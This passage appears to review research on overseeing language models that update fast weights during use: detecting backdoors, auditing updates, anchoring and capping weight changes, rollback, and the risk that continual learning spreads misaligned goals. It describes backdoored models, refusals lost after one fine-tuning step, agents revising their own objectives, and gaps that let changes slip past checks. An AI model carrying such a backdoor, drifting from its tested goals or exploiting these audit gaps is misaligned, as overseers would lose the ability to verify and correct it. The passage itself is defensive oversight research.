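A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a trigger in the prompt activates. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) compared two quick ways to look for one. The main backdoor made a small code-writing model send web requests to the wrong host. In the first method, a script summarised the weight change on one page, mostly as lists of affected words. In the second, a script ran the original and changed models on six ordinary coding tasks, twelve forward passes in all, and listed the tokens that had become more likely. A language model then read the page and a description of what the update was supposed to do.

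| Models with the backdoor | Found from the weights | Found from the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 47 with all layers fine-tuned | 40 | 46 |
| 48 with a low-rank adapter | 0 | 41 |

The failure on adapters is a bad sign for fast weights, since hypernetworks generate this kind of change. The output comparison looks more promising and would need little enough compute to run after each chunk of text, but it covers only a few tasks and can miss changes that appear outside them.

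The method of Minder and colleagues is much slower. Before the agent asks any questions, the method needs activations for the first five tokens of 10,000 texts. That is 50,000 tokens, 50 times as many as End-to-End TTT reads between updates. The adapter of Goel and colleagues needs only one short answer, but someone has to train it in advance for the right kind of change.

False alarms also accumulate if an operator audits every update. With Bulut's weight summary, the language model flagged 7 of 320 harmless updates (2.2%). At that rate, a model that updates 100 times during a text would cause about two false alarms. The operator could audit less often, for example by comparing the current weights with the starting weights every 20 updates. This would also help detect a change that builds up in steps too small to notice individually.

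### Limiting what the model can write

In read-only mode, the model can use its fast weights but not change them. *TTT in VLA Models* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for robots, in which the model writes to its fast weights once per observation, then reads them unchanged through all the steps that work out the next movement. Tokens that represent actions never write, so the robot's planned movements don't directly become training data. An agent could similarly update its fast weights while processing a trusted manual and switch to read-only mode for unknown web pages.

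The harm from freezing a model's fast weights depends on how heavily the model relies on them. Freezing badly damaged the TTT-Linear models that Hu tested but hardly affected Cai and colleagues' smaller language model.

Zhou and colleagues also cap the size of each update, with a separate threshold for each layer. Their experiments don't show how much the cap hinders learning, because the robots never learned to choose objects reliably from a demonstration.

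Capping the size of each write doesn't by itself cap the total change. If each write has a size of at most 1, a hundred additive writes can still move the matrix by 100. A forget gate that never exceeds 0.9 would keep the total below 10, however long the text gets.

Normalisation prevents an unusually long key from making a write increase the error it is meant to reduce. With the delta rule, a write multiplies the error for its key by 1 − η‖k‖², where η is the step size. If the squared length of the key is 100 and the step size is 0.05, the error becomes four times as large and changes sign. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues divide the step by the key's squared length, plus a small term for shrinkage. They prove that each step reduces the loss on the current key and value, but the guarantee doesn't extend to earlier pairs or to the model's predictions.

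### Pulling the weights back

*Fast Spatial Memory with Elastic Test-Time Training* describes a method that pulls the fast weights back towards a reference point, called the anchor, after each chunk. If W′ is the matrix after the usual update and A is the anchor, then

W_new = W′ − λ F ⊙ (W′ − A)

where λ sets the overall strength and F gives each weight its own importance, based on how much it has been changing. If a weight has an anchor of 1 and has moved to 1.5, a pull of 40% brings it back to 1.3. In a linear-attention layer that starts at zero, a forget gate already does something similar.

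The choice of anchor matters for oversight because it determines whether a weight can keep drifting from its starting value. Suppose every chunk pushes a weight by 1 in the same direction, and a pull then moves it 10% of the way back to the anchor. If the anchor stays at the starting value, the weight never ends a chunk more than 9 away from it. If the anchor moves to the latest value after each chunk, the weight is 90 from the start after 100 chunks. If the anchor moves a tenth of the way to the latest value each time, the distance after 100 chunks is about 50 and still growing.

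A slowly moving anchor worked best in the researchers' tests. In a model that reconstructs scenes from images in four chunks, it raised quality from 26.9 to 30.0 decibels. But only a fixed anchor provides the most useful guarantee, that the model stays near the weights testers examined.

A model's behaviour can also change even when its weights stay close to their starting values. *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* reports that models whose parameters moved similar distances could lose different amounts of general ability. Bakman and colleagues' fragile models lost most of their refusals after a single step.

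A limit could instead apply to the model's internal features. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) fine-tunes an image model with a penalty for changes that make dictionary atoms appear or disappear. The fine-tuned model kept most of its original features and mainly changed how strongly it used them. A similar penalty on fast-weight updates might keep a monitor's dictionary valid for longer, but the dictionary would have to run at every update.

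### Repeating a fixed set of checks

An operator could also ask the model the same questions after each update and stop if the answers get worse. Stephanie Chan argues in her slides for the *CoLLAS 2025 keynote* (2025) that current evaluation methods take too much computation to run continually. A rough calculation supports this. Asking 500 questions of 30 tokens each, with answers of 300 tokens, takes 165,000 tokens. If the model updates every 1,000 tokens, the checks would use 165 times as many tokens as the task.

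A smaller set of questions is practical to run but gives less information. If a model passes 20 randomly chosen questions, its true failure rate could still be about 14%, since a model with that rate would pass all 20 about 5% of the time. Passing 500 questions would lower this figure to about 0.6%. A few checks can therefore detect a model that fails often, but not one that fails occasionally.

The checks should run on a copy of the current fast weights, because the test questions would otherwise update the model's own fast weights and change its later behaviour.

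### Resets, rollback and versions

A reset is the simplest way to undo a change. The operator discards the fast weights and any momentum, then loads the starting values. This removes everything the fast weights had stored, and nobody has to work out what that was. Zhou and colleagues reset their robots this way before each new task and carry no memory from one task to the next.

A reset undoes changes only to the model. It cannot recall an email the agent has sent, and an agent that has saved notes may read them in the next episode and relearn the same thing. A reset also comes too late to prevent problems within the episode, such as the harmful answers from Antonelli and colleagues' models.

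Rollback restores an earlier snapshot instead of the starting values, so the model keeps what it learned before the problem. Suppose an agent reads a misleading web page at token 40,000 and the operator discovers this at token 60,000. The operator can load the last snapshot from before the page and replay the log without it. But the rest of the log includes the agent's own text, which may repeat the page's claims and may write them into the fast weights again. It is safer to discard the log from the page onward and let the agent redo the work.

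A hybrid model's cache needs to be rolled back in the same way, because rolling back only the fast weights would leave the softmax layers with the old information. Deleting only the page's entries isn't enough, because the model computed the later entries after reading the page.

To know which version to restore, the operator has to record which fast weights produced each answer, along with the versions of the slow weights and the software. This is easy within one episode but takes more storage if the changes persist. In the model from the storage table, one complete state takes about 50 MB, so keeping one version for each of a million users would take about 50 TB.

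If all users share the changes, storage is less of a problem, but rollback affects everyone. Undoing an update from March would also remove whatever the model had learned from other users since then. To repeat the later updates without the bad one, the operator would need to have kept all the data those updates used.

### The debate about learning during deployment

The case for letting models learn after release is that a model with fixed weights has to look up or work out the same things again in every session. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (Chan, 2025) notes that researchers often regard continual learning as a major missing part of today's models, and calls its benefits "endless". The results so far support a more modest claim. Changed weights save memory and computation, and skipping the reset helped the robot that Tandon and colleagues mention, but models still recall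 details better from their context than from their weights.

Chan also warns that many evaluation and alignment methods assume a single model that doesn't change. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, makes the same point. If a model learns continuously from its users, its weights after six months are no longer the ones testers evaluated.

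*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (Terry and colleagues) adds two more specific concerns. The first is that a model's goals could change after release. This might happen because developers no longer control what the model generalises from its training, an agent reasons about its objectives and revises them, or goals spread between copies through shared memory or online learning. The second is that safety measures could lose what the post calls their "last-mover advantage". Safety training currently comes near the end of training, so little follows that could undo it, but a model that keeps learning would go on receiving updates that could.

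Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* predicts that the spread of bad goals during use will become a greater risk as AI systems retain more information, including through continual learning. According to the post, only Anthropic's risk report for Claude Mythos had explicitly discussed the problem for a particular model, while the system cards for Gemini 3.1, Grok 4.1 and GPT-5.5 had not.

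How far these arguments apply to fast weights depends mainly on how long the changes last. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi et al., 2026) distinguishes learning within one session, learning through an external information store, and lasting changes to a model's parameters. A linear-attention layer that is reset before each episode learns only within a session, although its weights change at every token. Each episode starts from weights that developers have tested, so safety training keeps its advantage at least at the start. If an operator saves the fast weights and reloads them the next day, the same layer makes lasting changes, and the safety case against continual learning applies much more directly.

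Supporters could reply that better training would make lasting changes less dangerous. *angles of attack for continual learning safety* expresses hope for advances that would make a model's character much harder to override, even by fine-tuning. But Bakman and colleagues' theorem means that questioning a model beforehand can't certify that such training has worked.

Another option is to keep lasting information outside the weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an operator can delete a harmful document from a store that the model searches. Notes can influence later behaviour, as weight changes can, but a person can read them, remove one without affecting the others, and check who wrote it. It seems sensible to reset fast weights by default and keep lasting information in a readable store until someone shows that lasting weight changes bring large benefits that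 notes can't.
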